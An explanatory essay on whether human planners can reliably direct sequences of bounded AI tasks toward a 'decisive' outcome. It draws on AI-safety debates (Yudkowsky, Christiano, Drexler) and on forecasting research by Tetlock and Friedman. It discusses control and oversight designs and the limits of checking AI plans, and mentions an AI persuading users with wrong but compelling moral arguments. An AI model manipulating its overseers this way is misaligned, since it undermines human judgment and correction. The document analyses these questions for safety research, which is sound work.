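# The reliability of human strategic judgment in directing sequences of AI tasks

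## How people would direct a sequence of AI tasks

Task-directed AI is a proposal for getting large benefits from very capable AI without giving it long-term goals. People would give the AI one limited job at a time. The AI would do the job, report the result and stop. People would then decide how to use the result and which job to assign next, until the results add up to something no single job could have produced.

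The safety of this arrangement depends partly on the people directing it, because an AI that carries out every order faithfully can still contribute to a disaster if the orders are unwise, badly sequenced or late. Nobody has yet directed a sequence of AI tasks to an outcome as large as the proposal's supporters have in mind. The evidence on whether a human team could choose and combine tasks well enough, and fast enough, therefore comes from related areas: political forecasting, project planning, wartime science, simulations, government crises and current work directing AI agents.

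### The proposal and its terms

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* is an early and detailed statement of the idea. Arbital was an online encyclopedia, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote much of its material on AI safety. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI whose abilities are at least as broad as a person's. A task-based AGI follows a series of orders from people, each of which it can satisfy with a limited amount of effort and resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a "genie", in contrast to a "sovereign", which pursues long-term goals in the world on its own.

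A *bounded task* has a limited scope, uses limited effort and then ends. "Design a factory for this vaccine within this budget" is a bounded task, but "Improve human health" is not, because more effort would always achieve more of it. A *task sequence* is a series of bounded tasks that people choose so that the results serve a larger goal. The *planner* is the person or team that chooses the tasks, orders them and decides how to use the results.

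The Arbital page gives several reasons why a genie might be easier to build safely than a sovereign. It can query its users before and during a task. It needs only enough power for the current task, so its builders can limit it. Describing a safe way to cure cancer, though hard, may also be simpler than describing everything that people value. Yudkowsky considers the gain modest, a step down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". A genie's users also face temptation for as long as they can use it.

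This case for safety depends on the assumption that "users can figure out intended goals" that are valuable and large enough to matter. Making the AI more obedient cannot satisfy this assumption, because it concerns the people planning the tasks.

An outcome is "large enough to matter" here only if it is *decisive*, meaning that it lastingly changes the overall situation, for example by ending a period of danger. Early AI safety writing used the term "pivotal act", which Arbital's *Pivotal act* restricts to actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Candidates include preventing the creation of any hostile superintelligence, at least for a time, and copying some fifty human researchers into computers that run them 10,000 times faster. Curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, do not qualify because neither would make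 advanced AI safe.

The planner has to reach a decisive outcome without making a *catastrophic error*, a mistake whose harm is very large and cannot be undone.

### An invented example: a vaccine in nine months

Suppose a new respiratory virus is spreading, and a national health agency has an AI that can do in hours any research job that would take an expert team months. The agency appoints six people to get a safe vaccine to the public within nine months. The table lists the bounded tasks they might give the AI and the judgments they would still have to make themselves.

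| Bounded task for the AI | What the planner must judge |
|---|---|
| None yet: the team sets the aim | (1) Whether a vaccine is the right aim, or a treatment would do more good. (2) How much risk the deadline justifies. |
| Survey what is known about the virus | (3) Whether the survey is complete enough to act on. |
| Propose candidate vaccines | (4) Which properties to ask for, such as a single dose or easy storage. (5) How many candidates to carry forward. (6) Whether to spread them over different production methods. |
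| Plan and analyse the animal tests | (7) Whether the results are likely to hold for people. (8) Whether to drop a candidate after one odd result or repeat the test. |
| Design a factory | (9) Whether to build before the human trial has reported. (10) Which candidate to build for. |
| Design the human trial | (11) Whom to enrol. (12) What result will count as success. (13) Whether the trial may begin. |
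| Analyse the trial data | (14) Whether to stop the trial early. (15) Whether to trust the analysis. (16) Whether to license the vaccine, and for which ages. |
| Draw up a delivery schedule | (17) Who comes first. (18) What to tell the public. |
| Analyse the first month's reports of side effects | (19) Whether a cluster of reports is chance or harm. (20) Whether to pause the campaign. |

Eight AI tasks would leave people with twenty judgments to make. The AI could advise on each, but someone would still have to accept or reject the advice.

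Mistakes in these judgments vary greatly in severity. If the survey turns out to be thin, the team orders another and loses a day. Building a factory for a candidate that later fails wastes a lot of money and perhaps months. Licensing a vaccine with a severe delayed side effect, and giving it to ten million people before anyone notices, would be catastrophic, because no later task can undo the injections.

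The vaccine example is easier than the case Yudkowsky and others have in mind. Vaccine makers have done this work many times, and regulators know what to look for. Above all, a trial on thousands of volunteers reveals most of a vaccine's effects before millions of people receive it.

### Four demands on the planner

The planner needs foresight. Judgment 9 is sound only if the team has a fair idea of how likely the candidate is to pass its trial, and judgment 1 requires comparing two futures, one of which will never happen. *Strategic judgment* is the ability to foresee where different courses of action will lead and to choose well among them on that basis. Without foresight, the planner may choose a task that is executed perfectly but was the wrong one to do.

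Sequencing is a separate skill, since a team can pick eight sensible tasks and still fail by ordering them badly. If the planner decides on easy storage only after the factory design is complete, the design is wasted. But a planner who delays the factory until after the trial will miss the deadline. The planner has to see which results other tasks depend on and which choices will rule out later ones.

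Most planners would be groups, so the outcome also depends on *group deliberation*. A toxicologist on the team of six may have noticed the odd animal result but kept quiet because the others were pleased with the candidate. Deliberation can bring out what each member knows, but if it is run badly, the team can end up more confident and less accurate than its best member.

The speed of a sequence also depends on *decision time*, the time people need to understand a result, choose the next task and approve it. When the AI finishes each task in hours, decision time takes up most of the total time. If the sequence is meant to achieve a decisive outcome, the deadline may depend on rivals' progress. In a 2021 dialogue with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Eliezer Yudkowsky expected that, even in a best case, the period in which only a very few actors had AGI would last between three months and two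 years. He thought one of them would have to do something within that period to stop the others from destroying the world. Ngo was much less sure about both the timing and the politics.

The demands conflict. Longer deliberation may improve foresight, but it uses up the time that the deadline allows.

### The arithmetic of chained decisions

A small error rate matters a great deal when many decisions must all be right. If each of *n* decisions independently has probability *p* of being right, the chance that all are right is *pⁿ*. At 95% each, the chance falls below one half at the fourteenth decision and is about 36% for twenty. For a 90% chance that all twenty are right, each would have to be about 99.5% reliable, which means about one mistake in two hundred decisions.

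Few people are that reliable at anything difficult, but a planner can also notice mistakes and reverse them. Let *c* be the share of errors that the planner catches and undoes in time. The chance of success becomes

(1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))ⁿ

If *p* is 95% and *c* is 80%, only 1% of decisions end in a lasting error, and the 36% rises to about 82%.

| Each decision right | All twenty right, no errors caught | All twenty right in the end, four errors in five caught |
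|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 67% |
| 95% | 36% | 82% |
| 99% | 82% | 96% |
| 99.5% | 90% | 98% |

If a team is right 95% of the time, catching four out of five errors has the same effect as cutting its error rate from 5% to 1%. To reach 90% overall, the team would have to catch roughly nine out of ten. These percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real planner, but they suggest that the ability to recover from mistakes deserves as much attention as the ability to avoid them.

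The formula assumes that a mistake in one decision does not affect the chance of a mistake in another. This is seldom true, because a team's errors often come from a single false belief and therefore cluster. Suppose a team has a 90% chance of understanding its situation and getting 99% of decisions right, and a 10% chance of misunderstanding it and getting only 59% right. The average is still 95%, but the chance that all twenty decisions are right rises to about 74%. When the team misunderstands its situation, it makes about eight mistakes in the programme. One error can also cause others, as when the wrong candidate leads to the wrong factory, and this lowers the chance of getting every decision right.

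Independence matters even more for catching errors. Ten checks that each miss half of all mistakes would together miss about one in a thousand if their misses were unrelated. Yudkowsky (2015) considered a safety scheme with ten human checks from different angles, and expected people to tend to miss the same things on several of them. In the extreme case, where all ten checks miss the same mistakes, they are worth no more than one. He was more worried about small divergences, none alarming in itself, that add up to a catastrophe over many rounds.

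The calculation also treats every mistake as equally fatal. Suppose only three of the twenty decisions could lead to a catastrophic error. If the planner has a 95% chance of getting each one right, the chance of at least one mistake among the three is 14%. Catching such a mistake helps only if the planner does so before acting, because the damage cannot be undone.

### How many decisions can people make?

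Yudkowsky's 2015 remarks come from a long exchange with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, in the comments below the Arbital page. Yudkowsky had explained that a genie does not try to forecast the distant future and that "that part is up to the humans". The AI carries out the short-term goals its programmers select, and the result is good if they have correctly linked those goals to long-term outcomes.

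Christiano asked what this restriction achieves. He compared the genie with a nearly identical system that consults a person only now and then, and otherwise predicts what instruction the person would have given and follows it. He argued that the genie is at a great disadvantage because it needs a person for every medium-term and long-term decision, which "will rapidly become impractical". The number of decisions also multiplies, because people will want help from other AI systems to decide well, and those systems in turn need people to make decisions for them. If every decision called for three advisory tasks, each with a decision of its own, there would be 81 decisions at the fourth level down and 120 in all beneath the first. Christiano therefore insisted that "human ability" in this design must mean the ability of people working together with other genies.

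Yudkowsky's reply addressed the twin and said little about the amount of human labour. Yudkowsky argued that predicting people fully and correctly is very hard, and that it is plausibly much easier to get a cautious genie to make a burrito when the genie has no idea what people would think about the long-term effects of burritos. A further comment gave the analogy of ten barrels that a person can see into and the AI cannot. The first nine hold red balls, so the AI reasonably predicts that the person will say "red" at the tenth, which holds white ones. The mistake is glaring to the person. Yudkowsky wanted to keep people involved because of cases like this, where past answers are a poor guide to a new question of value. Christiano thought that such mispredictions would mostly lead to harmless failures.

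The objection about labour is strongest against using genies permanently across a whole economy, which would require millions of decisions, and weaker against a single short programme. Six people can make twenty decisions in nine months, and perhaps two hundred, but not twenty thousand. In a large programme they would have to let the AI make the smaller choices by guessing what they would want, which means using Christiano's twin for most of the work.

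### How much depends on the people?

In 2019 the researcher Wei Dai compared five scenarios in which AI safety work leads to a good future, and rated each on several scales. One scenario was the "pivotal tool", an AI that performs one limited but decisive act and then waits for instructions. Dai rated it "low" for autonomy, "medium" for the difficulty of the safety problem, and "high" for "reliance on human safety", which roughly means reliance on the soundness of the users' judgment and values. Dai rated a sovereign AI "very high" for difficulty and "low" for reliance on human safety. These ratings suggest that a pivotal tool is easier for engineers to make safe than a sovereign AI, but depends more on its users' judgment and values.

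One critic thought that the rating for the pivotal tool should be "low". The critic imagined highly competent, cautious developers removing most later dangers with a single command, such as an order for the means to shut down unsafe AI projects with as little disruption as possible. Defenders of the rating pointed to the temptations of power. They also argued that people might acquire abilities faster than their moral thinking could adjust, or ask an AI for moral advice and receive wrong but extremely persuasive arguments. Finally, they distinguished how likely the users are to fail from how much would be lost if they did. This settles part of the dispute, because the outcome can depend heavily on the users' judgment even when that judgment is good.

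The remaining disagreement is about how many commands would be needed. If one is enough, the planner has to get only one decision right, though an enormous one. Others in the same discussion doubted that one would be enough. After such an act, a small group would hold an obedient AI that many governments would want to seize, and the group would need to know what to do next. Similarly, the fifty fast-running researchers in Arbital's example would still have to solve the safety problem, and they might fail.

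### Drexler's version: an institution as the planner

The engineer K. Eric Drexler would divide the planner's work across an organization. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued for thinking of advanced AI as a range of services rather than a single mind with goals. A later note by Drexler calls this arrangement an "open agency" and separates four functions. People supply goals as prompts. Several AI models produce competing plans, most of which go unused, and other models criticize them. Task-oriented agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a schedule and a budget, while independent monitors provide the basis for revising it. Drexler's examples are building a factory, deploying a communication system and developing a drug.

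The model for directing a sequence of AI tasks is the ordinary large institution. Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes planning teams that generate alternatives, decision-makers who compare them and choose, and operational units that carry out bounded tasks. Organizations like this have sent spacecraft to the Moon even though no single person in them understood everything involved.

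Drexler's design mainly raises *c*. Competing proposals and critics should expose errors before anyone acts, and small steps limit the damage an uncaught error can do. But people still choose among the plans, with advice from AI systems that point out problems and trade-offs. The design also adds the usual difficulties of institutions, since decision-makers have to read the criticism and sometimes act on it. The critics must also fail in different ways from the planners, or they will miss the same errors, like Yudkowsky's ten checks.

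Andrew Critch, also an AI safety researcher, would spread the work even more widely. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he argues that several states and companies could bring about a decisive outcome piece by piece, whereas a laboratory that planned to do it alone would frighten its rivals into rushing. He concedes that many parties are harder to coordinate than one. Yudkowsky objected that the proposal was too vague for anyone to judge whether it was less frightening than the alternatives.

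### Could people check the decisive step?

All these designs assume that people can judge whether it is wise to use what an AI has produced. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky denied this for the cases that matter most. He argued that if people already knew how to bring about a decisive outcome, they could do so now without AI. If they need the AI, its plan must rely on facts about the world that they don't have, so they can't predict everything the plan will lead to. A plan whose effects they could fully foresee would come from a system weaker than they are in that field. Yudkowsky concluded that there is no decisive output that is "humanly checkable" and that people could safely use once they had checked it.

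The essay *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* argues that the danger lies in the plans themselves. If a plan were chosen at random from all those that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as fast-running copies of human brains, carrying it out would, with very high probability, kill everyone. If that is right, bounding a task offers little protection if the task is ambitious enough. Planners would not choose at random, but to choose well they would have to be able to check the plans, and Yudkowsky doubts that they can.

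Christiano replied the same month, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, that in nearly every branch of research and development, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* traces most of its author's disagreement with Christiano to this one belief.

The vaccine example partly supports Christiano. Nobody on the team of six needs to understand why a candidate works, because the trial will show whether it does. Mathematics is a more favourable case because a computer can check a proof line by line. Yudkowsky accepted this in the dialogue with Ngo. He said that if a decisive act consisted only of a machine-checkable proof, it would immediately become the obvious one to pursue, but he knew of none. Ngo suggested that science is harder to check because people have to understand and judge the results, and Yudkowsky agreed that this was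 one factor.

A trial works as a check only if people can tolerate its failure. In a later revision of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky uses the destruction of all the world's graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, as a stand-in for a decisive act. Nobody could try this on a small scale or fail at it a thousand times, if only because other people would notice. Much therefore depends on whether a planner can divide the route to a decisive outcome into steps that people can test one at a time. Drexler's examples can all be divided this way, unlike Yudkowsky's, but neither side has worked through a complete sequence that would settle the question.

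In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano described two options for planners who meet a step they cannot check. In his example, an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse whatever they do not understand and permanently give up much of what the AI could do for them.

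## Expert forecasts of world politics since the 1980s

A planner who cannot test a step before taking it has to forecast its results. Forecasts of world politics offer some evidence of how well people do this. They concern rival governments, movements and markets, which a planner seeking a decisive outcome would also have to account for. Since the 1980s, researchers have collected such forecasts from experts, officials and volunteers as numerical probabilities and compared them with what happened.

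### Scoring a forecast

One surprise rarely proves a forecast wrong. If an event given a 70% chance does not happen, the forecast may have been poor or the forecaster unlucky. Researchers therefore judge many forecasts together. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives a hundred events a 70% chance will see about seventy of them happen.

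Good calibration does not guarantee useful forecasts. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. The *Brier score* rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. For each forecast it is

(*f* − *x*)²

where *f* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster's score is the average over all forecasts. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and anyone who always answers 50% gets exactly 0.25.

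The table gives the scores for a set of statements of which 57% are true.

| Stated probability | Score when true | Score when false | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 57% | 0.185 | 0.325 | 0.245 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.354 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.43 |

Answering 90% for each of these statements gives an average score of 0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81, or about 0.354, which is worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. If the stated probability is *f* and a fraction *q* of the statements are true, the average score is (*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is the penalty for poor calibration, here 0.33² or about 0.109. The second term, about 0.245, is the uncertainty that remains even when *f* equals *q*.

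### Tetlock's study of 284 experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the first large test of expert political forecasts between 1984 and 2004 and published it as *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005. The 284 experts made some 28,000 predictions, according to Cato Unbound. According to a summary of the book titled *Expert Political judgment*, each question offered three possible outcomes, and the expert rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10. For example, the outcomes might be that a government would lose ground, hold its position or gain strength at the next election. Since the three options covered every possibility, Tetlock could calculate how well random guessing would do.

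Tetlock also compared the experts with simple rules and statistical models. Some rules assumed that events would occur as often as they had in the recent past, and others assumed that each country's latest trend would continue. The models were more elaborate and predicted a quantity from its own earlier values and those of related quantities. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* lists the results on Tetlock's accuracy measure, where higher scores are better.

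| Forecaster or rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Statistical models | 0.07 |
| Cautious extrapolation of each trend | 0.035 |
| Aggressive extrapolation of each trend | 0.025 |
| Experts with many small theories ("foxes") | 0.015 |
| All experts | 0.00 |
| Random guessing | −0.01 |
| Experts with one big theory ("hedgehogs") | −0.025 |
| Frequencies from the recent past (two versions) | −0.025 and −0.045 |

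The experts as a group did slightly better than random guessing and worse than extrapolation. The best human forecasters explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes, while the best statistical models explained 47%. But these models need a long series of past measurements, which a planner attempting something unprecedented will not have.

Education, years of experience and access to classified information made no significant difference to accuracy. Famous experts did slightly worse than obscure ones. Style of thinking mattered most. Tetlock described it with an ancient Greek saying that the fox knows many things and the hedgehog one big thing. Foxes draw on several theories and hold them tentatively, while hedgehogs explain most events with a single theory. Hedgehogs were even less accurate inside their own fields than outside them.

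This result complicates the choice of planners, because the people most eager to direct a plan for a decisive outcome may well be hedgehogs. Such a plan usually depends on one large theory about what makes the world dangerous and what would make it safe. Tetlock also had experts work through alternative scenarios before forecasting. The hedgehogs dismissed the scenarios and scored as before, while the foxes took them seriously, gave too much weight to unlikely ones and became less accurate.

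The experts were also overconfident. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that events they gave a 90% chance happened about 70% of the time.

### The dart-throwing chimpanzee

Newspapers reduced Tetlock's study to the joke that the average expert was about as accurate as a chimpanzee throwing darts. Tetlock had used the comparison himself, but he later objected to the popular conclusion that all expert forecasts are useless. In the opening chapter of Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015), he calls that conclusion "nonsense" and explains that the average expert did little better than guessing on many of the questions, but not all. Experts beat chance most easily on questions that looked one year ahead, and their accuracy fell towards chance at three to five years.

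Accuracy may also decline less with longer time horizons than this suggests. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* examined the scores in the 2005 book and found a smaller difference between short-term and longer-term forecasts than the Open Philanthropy researcher had expected from hearing about the study. Most of the book's "long-term" forecasts looked only three to five years ahead, so the book could not show whether anyone can forecast accurately beyond that.

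### Forecasts checked after 25 years

Tetlock had also asked a few people for forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years, and the last of these came due in 2022. Thirteen people answered in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries would declare itself a nuclear power and back this with a test explosion. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that national borders would change. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. The table gives the Brier scores, where lower is better.

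| Subject and time span | Specialists | Other forecasters | Actual frequency as the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

All the scores are far below 0.25 because change was rare. Anyone who gave every country a zero chance of going nuclear would have scored 0.12 over 25 years. The last column is a harder test because it assumes a forecaster who knew in advance how many cases would change, but not which ones. Specialists on nuclear weapons easily beat that forecaster over 10 and 25 years. On average, they gave a 72% chance over 25 years to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to those that did not. Specialists on borders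 also beat that forecaster, but did no better than people from other fields.

The study thus found that people who spent about a minute on each country showed real foresight over a generation. The evidence is thin, however, because only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status. Tetlock had also chosen slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a published commentary, likewise argues that if forecasting over such periods is possible at all, "it will be found here".

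Forecasters also had trouble adding up risk over time. An independent 1% risk each year grows to about 63% over a century, and small error rates build up in the same way over a chain of decisions. Forecasters who gave an event a 10% chance or more in the first five years tended to raise their estimates too little for longer periods. A planner who makes this mistake will underestimate the danger of a long programme, even with a sound estimate for each step.

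The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years. Specialists on nuclear weapons put it at 5%, and the others at 13%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues then recalculated the scores as if a nuclear war had broken out in that period. The specialists' average Brier score became 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. We cannot tell from a single run of history whether the true risk was tiny or the world was lucky.

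Catastrophic errors pose the same problem. People who dismiss a rare disaster score very well until it happens, so choosing planners by past accuracy could favour those who underrate the risk. Tetlock and his co-authors recommend the *logarithmic score* for such events. When the event happens, the penalty is −ln(*f*), where *f* is the probability the forecaster gave it. This penalty grows without limit as *f* approaches zero, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1. The logarithmic score would discourage forecasters from rounding a small chance of disaster down to zero, but it still cannot measure the risk of a disaster that has never happened.

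### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started a forecasting tournament. Five university teams submitted daily forecasts on the same questions about world affairs. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited more than twenty thousand volunteers over four years. According to Tetlock and Gardner, the project beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. IARPA then dropped the other teams.

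*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes controlled experiments that the project also ran on its volunteers. The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to different kinds of training and to work alone or together. The most effective training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Training in building scenarios also helped, but less.

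In the first year, some forecasters worked alone, some worked alone but could see how others had answered, and some joined online teams of up to 25 people. The teams were the most accurate and the isolated forecasters the least. Team members shared articles, explained their reasons and criticised each other's arguments, and the more they commented, the better they tended to score. However, these teams were told how to disagree usefully and had no stake in any particular policy.

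After the first year, the researchers placed the top 2% of forecasters, sixty people, in five teams of twelve and called them *superforecasters*. These people then pulled further ahead, whereas they would have slipped back towards the average if their first-year results had been mostly luck. The table gives the second-year scores for questions that stayed open at least a month. Mellers and her co-authors used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so the figures here are half of theirs.

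| Second-year group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| In teams, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the first week of a question, the superforecasters were already about as accurate as untrained people working alone were in the last week. Good forecasters can therefore support a planner's decision weeks earlier. But the superforecasters' own average error fell by more than two thirds between the first week and the last, because more news had arrived and less could still change. A planner who has to commit early must rely on the less accurate early forecasts.

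Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and the longest for 418. Open Philanthropy says most of the project's forecasts looked one to six months ahead. This range suits a sequence of bounded tasks better than a single grand plan. A planner can forecast whether a candidate vaccine will pass its next test, then forecast again once the result is in. Choosing the overall aim still requires looking much further ahead, and the project provides no evidence about forecasts over that range.

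Even very good short-range forecasts contain many errors. According to *Research summary prediction polling*, the project's best method was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of its daily forecasts on 200 questions. If each of the vaccine programme's twenty judgments depended on one independent forecast that accurate, and nobody corrected mistakes, all twenty would be right about 5% of the time.

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 of the volunteers and found that they were above average in intelligence and political knowledge. A planning team could recruit such people, but it would have more trouble writing similar questions, with answers that everyone could agree on once a set date had passed. One of the questions was whether the Italian prime minister Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012.

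Open Philanthropy, a funder that tried to forecast the results of its own grants, found that the things that mattered most to a decision were often impossible to state precisely, or took far too much effort to do so. Staff wrote the forecasting questions quickly, and few questions had a clear record of similar cases to draw on. A planner deciding whether a survey of a new virus is "complete enough to act on" would face the same difficulty.

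Writing good questions takes knowledge of the subject, so superforecasters could not replace experts. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that political experts are very good at asking insightful questions, imagining possible futures and sketching options. He thinks they are much weaker at estimating how likely each future is. A planning team could therefore have specialists propose tasks and describe what might go wrong, and have tested forecasters estimate how likely each possibility is.

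### Overconfidence among security officials

Few volunteers in forecasting tournaments ever make decisions of state, but the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman tested officials who might. His *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports 63,130 judgments by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They were studying at four defence colleges, and in most groups over 90% took part. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most of the statements were about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

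When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true about 58% of the time, or 57% counting only the answers they gave as percentages rather than in words. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them would have done better by answering 50% to everything. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the value of that knowledge. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have improved their scores by being less certain of every answer.

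Overconfidence is especially harmful to a plan with several parts. Suppose a plan works only if four independent assumptions are all true, and the planner gives each a 90% chance. The planner then expects the plan to work about two times in three. If such assumptions are true only 57% of the time, the plan will work about one time in ten.

The officials were also too ready to believe whatever statement they were given. Friedman showed this by giving half of a group one statement and the other half its opposite. For example, one half estimated the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two halves' average answers should add up to 100%. Across 280 such questions, the sum averaged 110%, and it exceeded 100% on 244.

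This bias towards false positives could mislead a planner who asks only "Will this task work?", because the question makes success easier to imagine than failure. Friedman recommends dividing the probability among several possibilities. He gives the example of US analysts who asked in 2002 whether Iraq was buying aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. They might have done better to weigh other explanations at the same time, including the correct one, that the tubes were for rockets.

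Brief training improved officials' scores. Friedman gave randomly chosen officials a short explanation, with a graph, of how overconfident earlier groups had been. They spent an average of two minutes on it and then scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who had not seen it (lower is better). Almost all of the improvement came from greater caution. The trained officials still scored worse than someone who always answers 50% would, and each official took only one survey, so we don't know how long the effect lasted.

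Officials may judge better in real decisions than in these surveys, because they put more effort into a war plan than a questionnaire, and a government can consult specialists, collect more information and argue about the evidence. Friedman describes his results as a measure of intuition, which is only one input to a decision. He argues that intuition still matters because first impressions influence the analysis that follows, and officials under time pressure often have little else to go on. Discussion among people with different views can reduce errors, but like-minded people often push each other to greater extremes.

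Written intelligence forecasts have sometimes shown too little confidence rather than too much. Friedman cites David Mandel and Alan Barnes, who checked 1,514 forecasts from the Middle East division of a Canadian intelligence agency and found that the analysts were consistently underconfident. Professional culture may be one reason, since an analyst may lose more from a bold mistake than from excessive caution. Two smaller studies of US intelligence had mixed results.

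An underconfident planner may also pass up a task that would have worked. Friedman suggests treating an outcome that seems likely as closer to a 60% chance than 90%. That would have helped most of the officials in his surveys, but it would have made the Canadian forecasts worse. A planner therefore can't discount all advice by the same amount, and has to base the correction on each adviser's track record.

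Planners could build such a record by having every team member write down, before each AI task, the chance that the result will meet a stated standard. After a few dozen tasks, the team would know whose 90% forecasts come true about 90% of the time. Friedman's procedure for scoring a group and giving each member feedback took about twenty minutes.

### Forecasting the effects of a choice

Nearly all of this evidence concerns predictions of what will happen, but a planner has to know what will happen *if* the team does one thing rather than another. A forecast of what a particular action will lead to is a *conditional forecast*, and every choice between two tasks requires at least two of them. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* describes every policy as a claim about how the future will unfold.

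Forecasts of what would happen under different actions are hard to score because only one of the actions is taken. Suppose a planner gives a vaccine programme a 70% chance of success with an early factory and 40% without one. If the team builds the factory, it can't observe what would have happened without it, so it can't measure the advantage that led it to build early. The Good Judgment Project included some conditional questions, but it too could compare forecasts only with what happened.

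Scoring the branch that occurs can also mislead. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) distinguish the probability of an outcome *Y* when *X* happens, P(*Y* | *X*), from its probability when someone intervenes to make *X* happen, P(*Y* | do(*X*)). For example, if teams built factories early mainly when they already had excellent candidates, early factories would be associated with success even if they did nothing to cause it. A forecaster could predict this pattern perfectly and still give bad advice to a team with a weak candidate.

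A vaccine trial shows what happens with and without the vaccine by randomly assigning thousands of volunteers to receive either the vaccine or a placebo. A planner can use such trials for some bounded tasks, but nobody can assign a strategy to half of the world's governments and compare them with the other half. Tetlock called a 2015 class on forecasting "Counterfactual History: The Elusive Control Groups in Policy Debates". In the class, published as *Edge Master Class 2015*, he described what forecasting tournaments had achieved as a glass "one-third full or two-thirds empty".

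IARPA later paid for research on *counterfactual forecasts*, which are statements about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. People rely on these whenever they draw a lesson from a failure, but IARPA found no earlier systematic research on how to improve them. Its programme Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS) had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations, because researchers could change an action and run the events again, which nobody can do with real history.

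IARPA says the programme improved analysts' ability to learn from the past, but its summary gives no accuracy figures. *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, a 2021 War on the Rocks article by Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock, is slightly more specific. It reports that research in simulated worlds reinforced the earlier finding that top forecasters can give well-calibrated probabilities. It gives no scores either, so it is unclear how large the effect was and how much the forecasters' skill depended on the simulation.

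In a pilot study described in the same article, researchers examined what experts believe about choices in real history. They interviewed 15 specialists on relations between the United States and China and sorted their opinions into four schools of thought. They then estimated how likely each school would consider five future events, and how those estimates would shift if the past had been different. They estimated that the school most worried about China would lower its probability of a Chinese military attack within ten years from 39% to 32% if the United States had consistently pressed Taiwan to prepare its defences. If the United States had not invaded Afghanistan and Iraq, the estimated chance of an attempt to seize Taiwan would fall by only three percentage points.

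These numbers are interpretations of other people's beliefs, and nobody can check them against events. They suggest that experts may argue fiercely over choices that, on the experts' own assumptions, would change little. A planner seeking a decisive outcome has to recognise in advance the rare action that would change a great deal. Historians with decades of hindsight still dispute which past actions had such large effects.

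*ForecastBench-Sim* offers a way to get stronger evidence by using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which several civilisations compete. Researchers save a game at its sixtieth turn, change one thing, such as a civilisation's form of government, and let the game continue. Forecasters read a report on the saved game and predict what the change will lead to. Their predictions are then checked against the continued game. Repeating this many times would measure how accurate a person's conditional forecasts are.

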